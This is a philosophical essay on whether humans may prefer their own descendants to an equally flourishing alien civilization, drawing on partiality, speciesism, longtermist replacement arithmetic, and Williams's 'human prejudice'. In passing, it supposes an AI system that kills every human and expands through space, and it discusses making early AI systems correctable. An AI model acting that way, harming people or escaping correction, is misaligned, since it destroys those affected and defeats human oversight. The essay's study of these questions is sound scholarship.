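# Preferring a human future to an equally flourishing alien one: partiality, speciesism and AI successors

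## What is being compared when a human future is preferred to an alien one?

Partiality is the extra weight that people give to some beings because of a relationship to them, such as their own children, friends or compatriots. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about when it is justified. A less familiar case concerns humanity as a whole. The far future could belong to humanity's descendants or to another civilization that would flourish equally. Some people think that humans may prefer their own descendants, much as parents favour their own children. Others find the preference arbitrary, as favouring one's own race is. The same dispute now extends to AI successors, meaning artificial systems that would replace humanity as the main inhabitants or controllers of the future.

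### One region, two civilizations

Imagine a region of a thousand stars with room for one civilization. In one future, descendants of present humanity settle it, and a trillion of them live long, happy lives there over the civilization's whole history. In the other, an alien species settles it, and a trillion aliens live equally good lives there over the same span. Their science is as deep and their art as fine, and they have friendship or something that plays the same role for them. Neither future makes anyone outside the region better or worse off. The choice between these two futures is the equal-flourishing comparison. The first is a human-originating future, meaning a long-term future populated by beings who descend from present humanity, either biologically or in some wider sense, such as through culture. Anyone who relies on the term has to specify that wider sense.

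People often prefer a human future for reasons that don't depend on whose future it is. For example, aliens might turn out to be cruel, or humans might have a greater capacity for joy. An alien who came to believe these things would also have grounds to prefer the human future. If we stipulate that the two futures match in numbers, welfare, achievement and every other good that doesn't depend on a future's ties to someone, these reasons no longer apply. The only difference left is where the inhabitants came from, so any remaining preference for the human future rests on that.

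The case is artificial, because no one choosing between real civilizations would know that they were equally flourishing. Someone who knows a lot about human lives and very little about alien ones may sensibly lean towards the human future out of caution, but that caution would fade as they learned more about the aliens.

### Partiality and impartiality

Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, defines partiality as special concern for oneself and for others with whom one has a special personal relationship. Under this definition, the qualities of the favoured people are irrelevant. A father is partial if he helps his daughter because she is his, but not if he helps her because she is the most gifted child in the class. Lange's list of people who might owe one another special duties includes children, spouses, colleagues, compatriots and "even members of the same species". He gives no argument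 for the last entry, which is the one the alien case depends on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, on which a person is impartial only in a given respect and towards a given group. Her choices in that respect must not depend on which members of the group benefit or suffer. A professor can be impartial among her own children and among the applicants for a job, while still caring for her own children before anyone else's. Similarly, a government could be impartial among humans and still favour all of them over aliens.

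Moral impartiality adds to this formal idea the requirement that equal interests or goods get equal weight, whoever has them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that one individual's good matters no more than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. But equal weight does not mean equal treatment. Only one civilization can have the region, so treating the two alike would mean leaving it empty. The encyclopedia makes the same point with the example of a rescuer who can carry only one person out of a burning building. She could treat two victims alike only by letting both die.

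### Four claims behind one preference

A person who prefers the human future may be relying on either of two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the difference with a phone call that would make a friend happy. If what counts is simply that somebody will be happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and a call to a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do as well. If it also counts that the happy person is the caller's own friend, the reason is agent-relative. Thomas Nagel gave a formal test in 1970, and Derek Parfit later supplied the present names. The test is to write each reason as a general principle about any person *p* and any action *A*:

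- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

In the second principle *p* turns up inside the condition, so the reason varies with the person who has it. Principles about the two futures take the same form, and here it is easy to slip:

- If *A* will give the region to humans, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
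- If *A* will give the region to *p*'s own species, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The first of these is agent-neutral, although it sounds like loyalty, because its condition contains no *p*. It applies to aliens as much as to humans. Only the principle about *p*'s own species is agent-relative, and it gives humans and aliens each a reason to favour their own species.

There are, then, at least four things that someone might mean by preferring the human future, each with its own defender:

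1. The human future is better for everyone to want. "A universe that humans inherit is a better universe, and the aliens ought to hope for it too."
2. Human beings have a reason to prefer it which others need not share. "They are our descendants, and that is a reason for us, though not for the aliens."
3. Human beings are permitted to prefer it. "You do no wrong by siding with your own, and no wrong if you decline to."
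4. Human beings are required to prefer it. "Anyone who could secure the future for our descendants and didn't bother would be letting them down."

The claim that the human future is better for everyone fits badly with the stipulation that the two futures match in every good that does not depend on a tie to someone. Its defender has to hold that human origin is itself a good, which the aliens fail to appreciate. The agent-relative claim does not require this. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel grants Sidgwick that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but asks whether that standpoint should dominate practical reasoning, given that each person has their own life to live. Someone who shares this doubt could agree that neither future is better and still think that humans have a reason to want theirs. But Nagel's doubt concerns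 individuals, and applying it to a species is a further step.

Even a strict impartialist can permit someone to choose the human future over an equally good alien one. An act consequentialist, for example, thinks that people should always act so that the results are at least as good as those of any alternative, so she permits either choice when the outcomes are equally good. But she denies that human origin is a reason to choose the human future. A permission to favor the human future goes beyond her view only if it still holds when the alien future is somewhat better. Lange defines moral "options" as permissions to bring about an impartially worse outcome for the sake of one's own interests or those of one's intimates, such as two units of happiness for an old friend instead of five for a stranger. Comparing equally flourishing futures can show whether there is any reason of partiality,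 but finding out how strong that reason is requires comparing unequal ones.

The most ambitious claim is that we are required to prefer the human future. Lange writes that, on most accounts of duties to intimates, a person who neglects such a duty wrongs the intimate to whom she owed it. If our descendants never exist, it is hard to say who would be wronged. Whether they exist, and whether the aliens do, depends on how the scenario is specified.

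### Three versions of the choice

Both civilizations may already exist, and a rescuer may be able to save only one of them from a catastrophe. The individuals at risk are then already alive, and each has a claim to help. The humans include the rescuer's children, friends and fellow citizens, so she can justify much of her partiality without appealing to species. (Lange notes that a duty to a sister can take precedence even over a stranger's more urgent need.) The impartial response also changes. John Taurek argued in 1977 that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, because that gives each of them an equal chance. Most people disagree because five outnumber one. That objection doesn't apply when the two populations are equal, so a coin toss looks like a fair way to respect everyone's claim. If the rescuer saves the humans without tossing a coin, the aliens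 have grounds for complaint, even though the outcome is no worse.

The case is different if neither civilization exists yet and a present act determines which one will. Nobody dies or loses anything, and the civilization that never arises has no members to complain. The choice depends on the value of the possible lives and the wishes of people alive now, and moral theories disagree about how to count these. A comment in the online discussion *Thought experiment if human extinction improves the world* illustrates the disagreement with a choice between moderately happy humans and very happy AIs. According to the commenter, a hedonic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, would be showing unjustified speciesism by ranking the humans higher, but a person-affecting preference utilitarian can prefer human descendants without fault. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better or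 worse only by being so for particular individuals, usually those who exist or will exist whatever one does. The comment doesn't develop the argument, but the contrast holds up, because if merely possible beings have no claims, there is nothing to weigh against the wishes of existing people.

A person-affecting view can also favor aliens over humanity's descendants if the aliens will exist in any case and the descendants' existence depends on how events unfold. The blog post *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) considers such aliens, whom an expanding civilization from Earth would eventually influence. On this view the aliens count directly, while the human descendants, however numerous, matter instead as a means of benefiting them. The post acknowledges that it is uncertain whether any such aliens exist.

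Finally, one civilization may displace the other, which raises questions of harm and rights that a ranking of outcomes cannot settle by itself. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good, can agree that two futures are equally valuable and still deny that anyone may drive out the present inhabitants to get from one to the other. Hoping for a human future requires only a tie-breaker, but evicting aliens to secure it requires partiality strong enough to override a duty not to harm. Lange reports a view on which this duty is sometimes easier to override for the sake of intimates, so that a person might permissibly harm someone to provide a badly needed benefit for her sister or child, but not for a stranger. His examples are close relatives, and remote descendants are much weaker candidates. If the aliens are the aggressors, humans have a complaint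 that does not depend on species, since a neutral third party could make it on their behalf.

### Speciesism as a description and as a charge

Critics of the preference for humans often call it speciesist. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster 2022) traces the word to Richard Ryder, an Oxford psychologist who coined it in 1970 and circulated it in a leaflet about the treatment of animals. Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both men meant the word to echo "racism", and Singer defined it as a prejudice or bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species.

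*Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* summarizes the choice Singer gives anyone who ranks all humans above all animals. They can name a characteristic that justifies the ranking, but any characteristic that every human has, including infants and people with severe brain damage, some animals will have too. Or they can appeal to membership of the human species, an appeal Singer considers morally equivalent to racism or sexism. Humans have no superior characteristic to cite against aliens who flourish as humans do, so a preference for humans must rest on species membership or some relationship that comes with it. This makes the alien case a cleaner test of Singer's charge than the animal case.

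"Prejudice" and "bias" imply blame, and philosophers disagree about whether the definition of speciesism should too. *What Is Speciesism?* (Horta 2010) defines it as the *unjustified* disadvantageous consideration or treatment of those who do not count as members of one or more particular species. Under this definition nobody can defend speciesism; they can only argue that favouring humans is justified and therefore not speciesist. Other writers, including Carl Cohen (mentioned by Horta) and François Jaquet (mentioned by Hopster), use the word descriptively, for treating beings better or worse because of their species, and leave open whether that is wrong. The descriptive use is safer for the alien case, because under Horta's definition it is easy to assume the conclusion when deciding whether to call a preference speciesist.

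Horta also discusses a narrower definition, on which speciesism is discrimination on the basis of species membership alone. On that definition, someone who favoured humans because of a relationship to them would not count as speciesist, even if the preference were unjustified. Horta rejects the definition by comparison with racism. A Ku Klux Klan member who disregarded other races because he felt no sympathy for them would still be a racist. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, likewise thinks that a good definition of speciesism has to match a good definition of racism. This seems correct as a point about the word, but it does not show that every appeal to a relationship is unjustified, and on Horta's own definition only the unjustified ones are speciesist.

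### The main positions

Singer and many later animal ethicists hold that species has no moral weight of its own. On that view, a future's human origin is no reason to prefer it to an equally flourishing alien one. Others reject all partiality. William Godwin asked in 1793 what magic there was in the pronoun "my"; Lange considers Shelly Kagan's 1989 work the most forceful modern case and cites Roger Crisp for a more recent one. Among those who accept partiality, Samuel Scheffler defended a permission to favour one's own concerns, while W. D. Ross and H. A. Prichard recognized duties but no such permissions. Lange thinks common sense includes both. These positions concern oneself, one's family and one's friends, so extending them to a species requires a further argument.

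Jaquet lists Michael Wreen, Carl Cohen, Cora Diamond, Chappell and Bernard Williams among the philosophers who see nothing wrong with speciesism in the descriptive sense. Not all such defences help justify preferring humans to equally flourishing aliens. Cohen relied on morally relevant differences between species, and the stipulation of equal flourishing leaves few of these. Kagan, in more recent work, ranks humans above animals because humans are persons or could have been. This is a form of personism, the view that capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than species, give a being its higher standing. Aliens who build a civilization as good as humanity's have those capacities too. Williams's defence does not depend on any such difference. He thought that ethics is inescapably a human project, and that a bias towards human beings can be defensible and still be a bias.

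## Does an impartial judge have any reason to favour the human future?

A judge who ranks whole futures from Sidgwick's point of view of the universe needs a way of adding up the goods of individuals. Total utilitarians sum everyone's welfare and subtract suffering. Suppose that either a trillion humans or a trillion aliens might settle the thousand stars, and that each life would be worth 50 units of welfare. Both futures then total 50 trillion units, so a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer either.

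A very small change would end this indifference. If the alien future held one more person with a life as good as the rest, its total would be 50 units higher and a total utilitarian would have to prefer it. The extra alien would make no difference to an average utilitarian, who ranks futures by welfare per person, but she would prefer the alien future if each life in it were worth 50.001 units. Neither gives any weight to the humans' origin, so even the smallest difference in total or average welfare decides which future she prefers.

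An impartial judge might deny that the two futures are exactly equal, because human art and alien art could be too different to measure on a common scale. In that case, adding one happy alien need not make the alien future better, just as slightly higher pay at a law firm does not usually settle the choice for someone torn between law and music. But this reasoning does not favour humans in particular, since a judge who leaned towards the aliens could use it to ignore a small surplus on the human side.

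The verdict can sound odd because people who worry about the distant future usually talk about humanity's future. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority, is not tied to humans or their descendants. A longtermist has to accept only that people can influence the long-term future and that what happens then is very important. Beyond that, she may care about human cultures, biodiversity or the happiness of every sentient being. Horta and Rozas treat sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences, as enough for moral consideration. They are writing about animals, but an alien who can suffer also meets that condition.

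### What extinction costs if someone else would use the stars

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because survivors of the lesser war could rebuild and their descendants might live for an immensely long time.

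Parfit's reasoning assumes that nobody else would do what those descendants would have done. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, an online post, draws on several writers who question this. It quotes Maxwell Tabarrok, who argued in 2022 that the importance of human survival depends on how often intelligent life arises. Tabarrok imagined an astronomer who sees artificial light on the night side of a nearby planet. One civilization so close would suggest billions of others in the galaxy. If humanity destroyed itself, some other species would probably take its place. The two wars would then differ little in the long run, so which step was worse would depend on the immediate deaths, which are 99% of humanity in the first step and 1% in the second.

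Suppose a human future in some region would be worth 100. Let *q* be the probability that another civilization would use the same resources if humans died out, and let *r* be the value of what it would do with them, as a proportion of the human value. Without humans, the region would be worth 100*qr* on average, so the expected loss from extinction is 100(1 − *qr*), leaving aside the people who die at the time.

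| Probability of replacement (*q*) | Relative value of the replacement (*r*) | Long-run loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 125 |

A negative loss means the region would do better on average without humans, because its likely heirs would use it better. When *r* is below zero, the heirs' future would contain more bad than good, so human survival is worth more than it would be if the universe were otherwise empty. An impartial judge may lower *r* only because of how the heirs' lives would go, not merely because they are aliens.

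We can put numbers on Parfit's comparison. Suppose the lives of everyone alive today count as 1 unit, humanity's future is worth 100 units, and the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people would certainly recover. Going from peace to that war loses 0.99 units. Going from that war to one that kills everyone loses another 0.01 for the remaining people plus 100(1 − *qr*) for the future. This second loss is 100.01 in an empty universe and 10.01 if *qr* is 0.9, which is still about ten times the first loss. Parfit's ordering reverses only when *qr* rises above about 0.99, or about 0.999999 if the future is worth a million times as much as the present. So Tabarrok is right that likely successors shrink the gap between the two losses, but the gap closes only if it is nearly certain both that successors would come and that they would do as well.

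Some philosophers take high values of *q* seriously. William MacAskill wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably give a 90% chance to another technological species evolving if *Homo sapiens* died out, and a 90% chance to aliens settling the systems that humans would have settled. He thought one could also expect the aliens' civilizations to be about as valuable as ours. If these chances are independent, and the new species would also go into space, the probability that nobody replaces us is 1% and extinction loses 1 unit out of 100. Toby Ord, replying to MacAskill, thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect, and nobody has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

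Tabarrok drew a further conclusion about risk. Nick Bostrom had proposed that people concerned with the future should maximize the probability of avoiding existential disaster. This caution makes sense in an empty universe. Suppose a technology is equally likely to end humanity or raise the value of its future from 100 to 180. The gamble is worth 90 on average, so a judge should turn it down. But if *qr* is 0.9, human extinction still leaves a value of 90, the average rises to 135, and she should accept (again leaving aside the people killed). Tabarrok thought this reasoning made AI and biotechnology look better, since each might bring ruin or abundance. The inference is doubtful for AI. A pandemic that killed every human would leave the stars free for others, but an AI system that killed every human and then expanded through space would use up those resources itself and might destroy alien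 civilizations on the way.

### Aliens who would settle somewhere else

The formula works only for aliens who would take over the resources that humans leave unused. Suppose instead that aliens will settle distant regions whatever happens here, and that their futures are worth a million units. Humanity's future, worth 100 units, is then a tiny fraction of all value, but extinction would still reduce the total by 100, from 1,000,100 to 1,000,000. Tabarrok sometimes moves too quickly from humanity's tiny share of cosmic value to the conclusion that its survival hardly matters.

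Aliens might also reach only part of the region, or reach it late. If they would settle 30% of what humans would have settled, and do equally well there, extinction loses 70% of the value. Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of AI, estimates from how early humans appeared in the history of the universe that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away. Aliens at that distance could not arrive for at least 100 million years. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), he concludes that a great deal depends on what happens to the stars around Earth, even if friendly aliens exist beyond them. Two expanding civilizations might also trade or fight where they meet, changing the value of each other's futures. The only general method is to estimate the value of the whole universe with humans and without them, and take the difference.

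Two hypotheses in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* correspond roughly to the two unknowns in the formula. The civ-saturation hypothesis is that space-faring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them, which puts *q* near 1. The civ-similarity hypothesis is that humanity's civilization would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as the others would, which puts *r* near 1. If both are true, whether humanity settles space matters little in the long run, though how humanity behaves if it does settle space may matter a lot.

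An example with invented figures illustrates the practical consequences. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of becoming a space-faring civilization, and 40% of space-faring human civilizations would have good values and act on them. The chance of a good human future is then 20%. A programme that prevented nuclear wars might raise the 50% to 60%, and one that improved humanity's values might raise the 40% to 48%. Either would raise the chance of a good human future to 24%, so in an empty universe they look equally worthwhile. In a crowded universe where other civilizations also turn out well 40% of the time, preventing nuclear war only replaces an alien civilization with a human one that is no more likely to turn out well, whereas improving humanity's values still raises the chance that the stars are used well.

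The post therefore suggests that, if the hypotheses hold, longtermists should give less priority to nuclear and biological extinction risks and more to the quality of whatever civilization humanity creates, though there would still be reasons to protect people alive now. It also proposes designing early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space, so that a system with bad values would leave space to others. Under the proposal, humans could remove that preference once they could reliably correct the system.

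The case for saturation rests on models of how common intelligent life is, and partly on decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it would be evidence for, including what the person's exact copies elsewhere in the universe are doing. Crowded universes would contain more of these copies, so on this theory people may have to act as though their universe were crowded, even if they think it probably isn't. Readers who reject evidential decision theory will give saturation less weight. The post's main argument for similarity is that someone who knows nothing about how ancestry affects a civilization should expect humanity's to be average. It also suggests that only a narrow range of species may be capable of reaching the stars. The post introduces a research project and doesn't estimate how likely either hypothesis is, so it is better read as a list of what would have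 to be true for its conclusion to hold.

### Importance in a crowded universe

Aliens might also matter to the value of humanity's survival even if no one takes our place. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, distinguishes value from significance. A thing is significant if it has or brings about enough value to deserve attention, and how much it deserves depends on what else is in view. A stain on one's suit deserves no attention beside a terrible tragedy. Kahane defines cosmic significance as importance when everything, everywhere, is in view. He thinks the size of the universe is no reason to feel insignificant, because almost all of that space contains nothing valuable. A person in agony, for example, matters as much in a vast empty hall as in a closet.

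Kahane thinks the existence of life elsewhere in the universe would make humanity insignificant. If Earth has the only life, its inhabitants are the only things that matter even from the cosmic standpoint, and their rarity makes them more valuable still, as a broken antique statue is more precious when few others survive. If there is life elsewhere, he assumes there is a great deal of it, so human significance is "massively diluted". He concludes that it would then make little difference whether humanity continued to exist. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anybody Out There* (2016) applies this argument to a case in which humanity destroys itself with nuclear weapons a century from now. This would be awful whatever else exists, but how much it would matter beyond humanity depends almost entirely on whether we are alone.

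A total utilitarian shouldn't accept Kahane's conclusion as it stands. A flood that drowns a village of a hundred people kills a hundred people, whether they are their world's whole population or a millionth of it. Kahane himself says that a thing's surroundings change how much of our attention it deserves relative to everything else, but not its intrinsic value. Crowding therefore reduces the loss from extinction only through replacement, which *q* and *r* already measure, and through the loss of rarity value. If 20 of humanity's 100 units came from its being the only intelligent life anywhere, the existence of distant aliens would reduce the loss to 80, and most of the reason to prevent extinction would remain.

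Kahane is closer to the utilitarian on the choice between humans and equal aliens. He grants that it is good, from the point of view of the universe, that beings like us exist, but adds that it is not especially important that they are human. Other beings as good or much better could have emerged on Earth or elsewhere. Humans matter as much as they do because they are here and, if life is rare, nobody could easily replace them. So someone can think human extinction is perhaps the worst thing that could happen in the universe and still have no preference between humans and an equally flourishing species for the thousand stars.

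### Would aliens make worse use of the stars?

Outside the thought experiment, nobody can stipulate that *r* is 1, and there are arguments that it is far lower. The best known comes from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. He describes minds that each lack one human value but keep nearly all the others, and in each case the future looks close to worthless. A mind that lacked only the human dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of having made a discovery or found a lover, without caring whether the discovery or the lover was real. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious subject to enjoy them.

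Yudkowsky thinks boredom is a human trait that other intelligent species would not necessarily share. An efficient agent needs to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and can then repeat the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. He has no objection to a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures we could never share, but he expects such a galaxy only if human values have shaped it.

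If this held for aliens, *r* would be near 0 and extinction would lose almost everything even in a crowded universe. But the argument works better for arbitrary goal systems than for evolved species. Yudkowsky's recurring example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and no species with that aim could survive millions of years of natural selection. A species that builds spaceships has probably had to raise young and cooperate in large groups. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes writers who disagree about how similar this would make its values to human ones. Brian Tomasik reports a suggestion by Simon Knutsson that a species must learn to cooperate before it can colonize space, and so would be fairly peaceful. Tomasik replies that a species could also stop its members fighting through authoritarian rule, or through a group loyalty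 that extends to no one else.

Soares considers evolved aliens separately in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, and is less pessimistic about them than about badly designed AI. He finds it plausible, though hard to predict, that a random alien species would produce a much worse future than ordinary humans would, even by standards that welcome diversity. He still expects an alien future to be far better than an empty universe, and thinks species that are both conscious and sadistic are fairly rare. Much of his doubt concerns consciousness. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at one to two or one to three, and presents these figures as guesses. Humans at least know that they themselves are conscious, whereas an alien civilization might have no conscious members and so no welfare to contribute, however impressive its science.

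Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) applies a similar thought to tolerance. A person who would gladly see the universe full of strange and happy minds is expressing a value that other intelligent beings need not share. In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes, and rejects, an argument that gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind, in the sense of being willing to respect the wishes of weaker creatures. Such kindness would matter greatly to humans who met these aliens, but it has less bearing on *r*. A species might be ruthless towards outsiders and live very happily among its own kind. If it had the thousand stars to itself, an impartial judge would count that happiness in full, and would mark the species down for cruelty only if it had victims.

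She would also have to consider humanity's victims. Horta and Rozas cite estimates that humans kill more than eighty billion land vertebrates and two trillion aquatic ones every year for use as resources, and they argue that farmed animals mostly live very badly. Space settlement could continue this for much longer and on a larger scale, and plans to reproduce Earth's ecosystems on other planets would spread the suffering of wild animals too. An alien species that had never farmed sentient creatures might therefore do better than humans with the same stars. Anthony DiGiovanni weighs factory farming, genocide and humans' unusual aggression among primates against their record of extending moral concern to other groups and partly to other species. He notes that all the evidence comes from one species. With so little evidence, I think an *r* somewhat below 1 is defensible, mainly because of the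 doubt about consciousness, but an *r* close to 0 is much harder to defend for evolved aliens.

Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to favour the human future than it seems. If the human future is worth 100 and the alien one is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, a judge who maximizes expected value is still indifferent. A cautious human judge might prefer the future of the species she knows, but an equally cautious alien judge who knew little about humans would prefer the alien future for the same reason. Both would be following the same agent-neutral principle, to prefer the safer prospect, and would disagree only because their evidence differs.

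Variety works in much the same way. Someone may think the universe is better for containing many kinds of mind and culture, as Soares does when he hopes humans will one day meet aliens, even though this would leave us with fewer stars. Suppose the aliens already have a hundred other regions and humans would otherwise have none. Giving the thousand stars to humans then adds a form of life that would not otherwise exist, and the aliens themselves could recognise this as a reason to do it. The same reason would favour the aliens if humans had the hundred regions and the aliens had none.

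### Better by whose standard?

Most arguments for a low *r* amount to the claim that an alien future would be worse by our lights. Whether that is an impartial reason to favour the human future depends on what "by our lights" means and on what makes one future better than another.

Moral realists believe there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. For them, human judgement is evidence about those facts, but it might be poor evidence, and aliens would have evidence of their own. If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, intelligent aliens should be about as likely as humans to discover them. A realist can still argue that humans are better judges, perhaps because humans are conscious and so know directly what pain is like. Unlike trusting human judgement merely because it is human, this argument would be impartial, since anyone who accepted its premises would have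 a reason to accept its conclusion.

A realist who has doubts about realism has some reason to favour humans, but a limited one. Suppose she is 80% confident that humans and aliens would converge on the same values and create equally good futures. The other 20% goes to the possibility that value depends on contingent features of human minds, in which case she thinks the alien future would be worth nothing. The average value of *r* is then 0.8. But if the aliens could produce over 25% more value than humans from the same stars whenever their values did converge, her doubts would not be enough to make her prefer the human future.

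On a human-relative account, "better" means better by standards that have their source in human attitudes. Someone who accepts this account can still be impartial and give the welfare of aliens full weight. Bernard Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which to judge, which might seem to rule out impartiality, but Kahane replies that this confuses where values come from with how far they apply. Even if the badness of pain depends on our attitudes, a mammal that died in agony long before humans existed still suffered something bad. If human standards can apply across millions of years to another species, they can also apply across space to aliens.

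Yudkowsky's list of what he wants from the future includes sentient beings who enjoy their experiences, do not repeat them endlessly, and go on learning and choosing freely. The matching principle is that if *A* will bring about such lives, *p* has reason to promote *A*. Because this principle doesn't mention *p*'s species or values, it is agent-neutral under the test from the theory of reasons, even if only humans happen to accept it. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz conclude that we should prefer humans to colonize space. They expect a future created by humans or their successors to overlap more with what we would want on reflection, because our preferences partly depend on human culture and the human brain. Their principle is that if *A* will lead to a future shaped by values like *p*'s, then *p* has reason to promote *A*. This principle is agent-relative, because its condition refers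 to *p*. Aliens could use it to conclude that their own species should colonize space, and neither side would be making a mistake.

Even the agent-neutral version relies on a standard that aliens may reject, and this seems unavoidable. In a discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, a reader asks whose idea of value to use when ranking futures. The person who replies says to judge by one's own values, and adds that someone who embraced every possible set of values would end up with no preferences. An impartial judge who is neutral between beings must therefore still favour some views of what is good for them over others in order to rank futures.

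We can test whether a judge is neutral between beings by asking whether she would judge humans who lived as the aliens do in the same way. Suppose the aliens spend centuries contemplating a single pattern and are deeply content. A hedonist will count their contentment in full. Someone who believes that a good life needs novelty will count it for less, and she is being impartial if she would say the same of human monks who lived that way. If she admires the monks but dismisses the aliens, she is not applying her standard consistently, and is favouring the monks because they are human.

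Arguments from values can also favour aliens over humanity's descendants, which people who want a human future may not welcome, because human values need not follow human ancestry. Over millions of years humanity's descendants might lose their curiosity and come to prefer endless repetition, while an alien species happened to develop friendship, humour and a love of discovery. Yudkowsky would think the coincidence very unlikely, but if it happened, everything he says in favour of human values would be a reason to give the thousand stars to the aliens.

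## Can loyalty to the species be a reason without a claim to greater worth?

A person can accept that an alien future would be just as good as a human one and still want the human one because it is ours. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, a well-known critic of utilitarianism, gave the best-known defence of this attitude in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death in 2003. Much of the lecture responds to Peter Singer on the treatment of animals. Williams discusses aliens only in the last pages, where he uses them to identify a loyalty that he thinks humans show one another all the time without naming it.

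### Mattering to us and mattering to the universe

Williams begins with older ideas about humanity's place in the universe. Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch praised human beings as splendid, and Martin Luther thought them wretched and fallen, but both believed that humans had a definite cosmic importance. For Luther, the human condition was one of God's central concerns. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell also assumed humans had a definite cosmic importance, though a very small one, when he wrote about the tiny earth and the pitiless expanses around it.

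Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which human life could be either important or insignificant. It can still matter to human beings. When we put humans first, he thinks, we need mean only that they are more important *to us*, just as a mother can hang her son's drawing in the kitchen without claiming that it belongs in a museum.

This answers the complaint that anyone who favours humans must think them more valuable than other creatures in some absolute sense. Someone can want humans to have the thousand stars without believing that this would make the universe better. But the lack of a cosmic point of view doesn't count against impartiality either, as Kahane argued. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of course notes on the lecture, adds that people who side with animals also judge from a human point of view.

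### "It's a human being"

Critics also ask why humans should matter more to us. "He's white" is not a good reason for hiring someone, and Singer thinks that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason for helping someone. Williams replies that few racists or sexists have treated race or sex by itself as a reason. At first they simply discriminated, and nobody they listened to asked them to explain. When they did have to explain, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weak. Such claims at least looked relevant to who should get a job or a vote, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the system going.

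People who favour humans are open about it, as their talk of human rights shows, and they usually offer no further claim to justify it. Williams says that hearing that human beings are trapped in a burning building is enough reason for us to send all the help we can, and he doubts that a further claim would add anything. Humans have language, literature and technology, but it is hard to see why that should settle who may eat whom. Williams also rejects the reply that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for whatever pigs and beetles do. He answers that the diversification of insects is as amazing as anything in evolution, and that calling culture "simply better" brings back the idea of a cosmic score.

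The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, in a 2010 essay on what ordinary humans would owe to enhanced ones, objects that this contrast with racism is an accident of history. A racist could drop the talk of intelligence and just say "he's white", and someone who favours humans could offer a bad rationalization, such as that humans have souls. Grau (2016) defends Williams against Savulescu and Singer in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replying that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work. In Grau's view, attempts to justify favouring humans tend to fail because concern for humans is at least as basic as anything we might cite to support it. He thinks this concern can be a deep fact about us even if we have it by accident.

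Grau is right about what Williams meant, and Williams concedes that the contrast doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. But Savulescu is still right on the point that matters, because a racist who gave up his false claims and went on preferring white people for their whiteness would still be a racist. If the lack of a supporting reason doesn't excuse him, it can't be what excuses a preference for humans.

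Williams draws another contrast with racism, but it doesn't hold for aliens. Animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. Williams says that a human who thought it was the only question about intelligent alien visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. Aliens capable of settling a thousand stars could ask us why we hoped to see humans there instead. They could dispute the answer "because you aren't human", just as black people can dispute "because you aren't white".

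### Does personism have a better foundation?

Singer's alternative to favouring humans is personism. In a passage that Williams quotes, Singer and Helga Kuhse cite self-awareness, rationality, moral sense and autonomy to explain why killing a human being is usually more serious than killing an animal. This view requires judging each individual separately. A newborn baby or someone with severe dementia would fail the test, but an alien engineer would pass. Williams asks why these properties should count when being human does not. Perhaps they count because we value them, but we also value being human. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again relies on a cosmic measure of worth.

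Savulescu thinks Williams has left out the possibility that the badness of pain gives people a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about. Williams had long denied that such reasons exist. On his account, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motives she already has. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau calls this a caricature. The motives Williams has in mind include loyalties, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as desires, and deliberation can change them. For example, an indifferent father who thought hard about what his daughter's life was like might come to care about her, and Williams could then say that he had a reason to.

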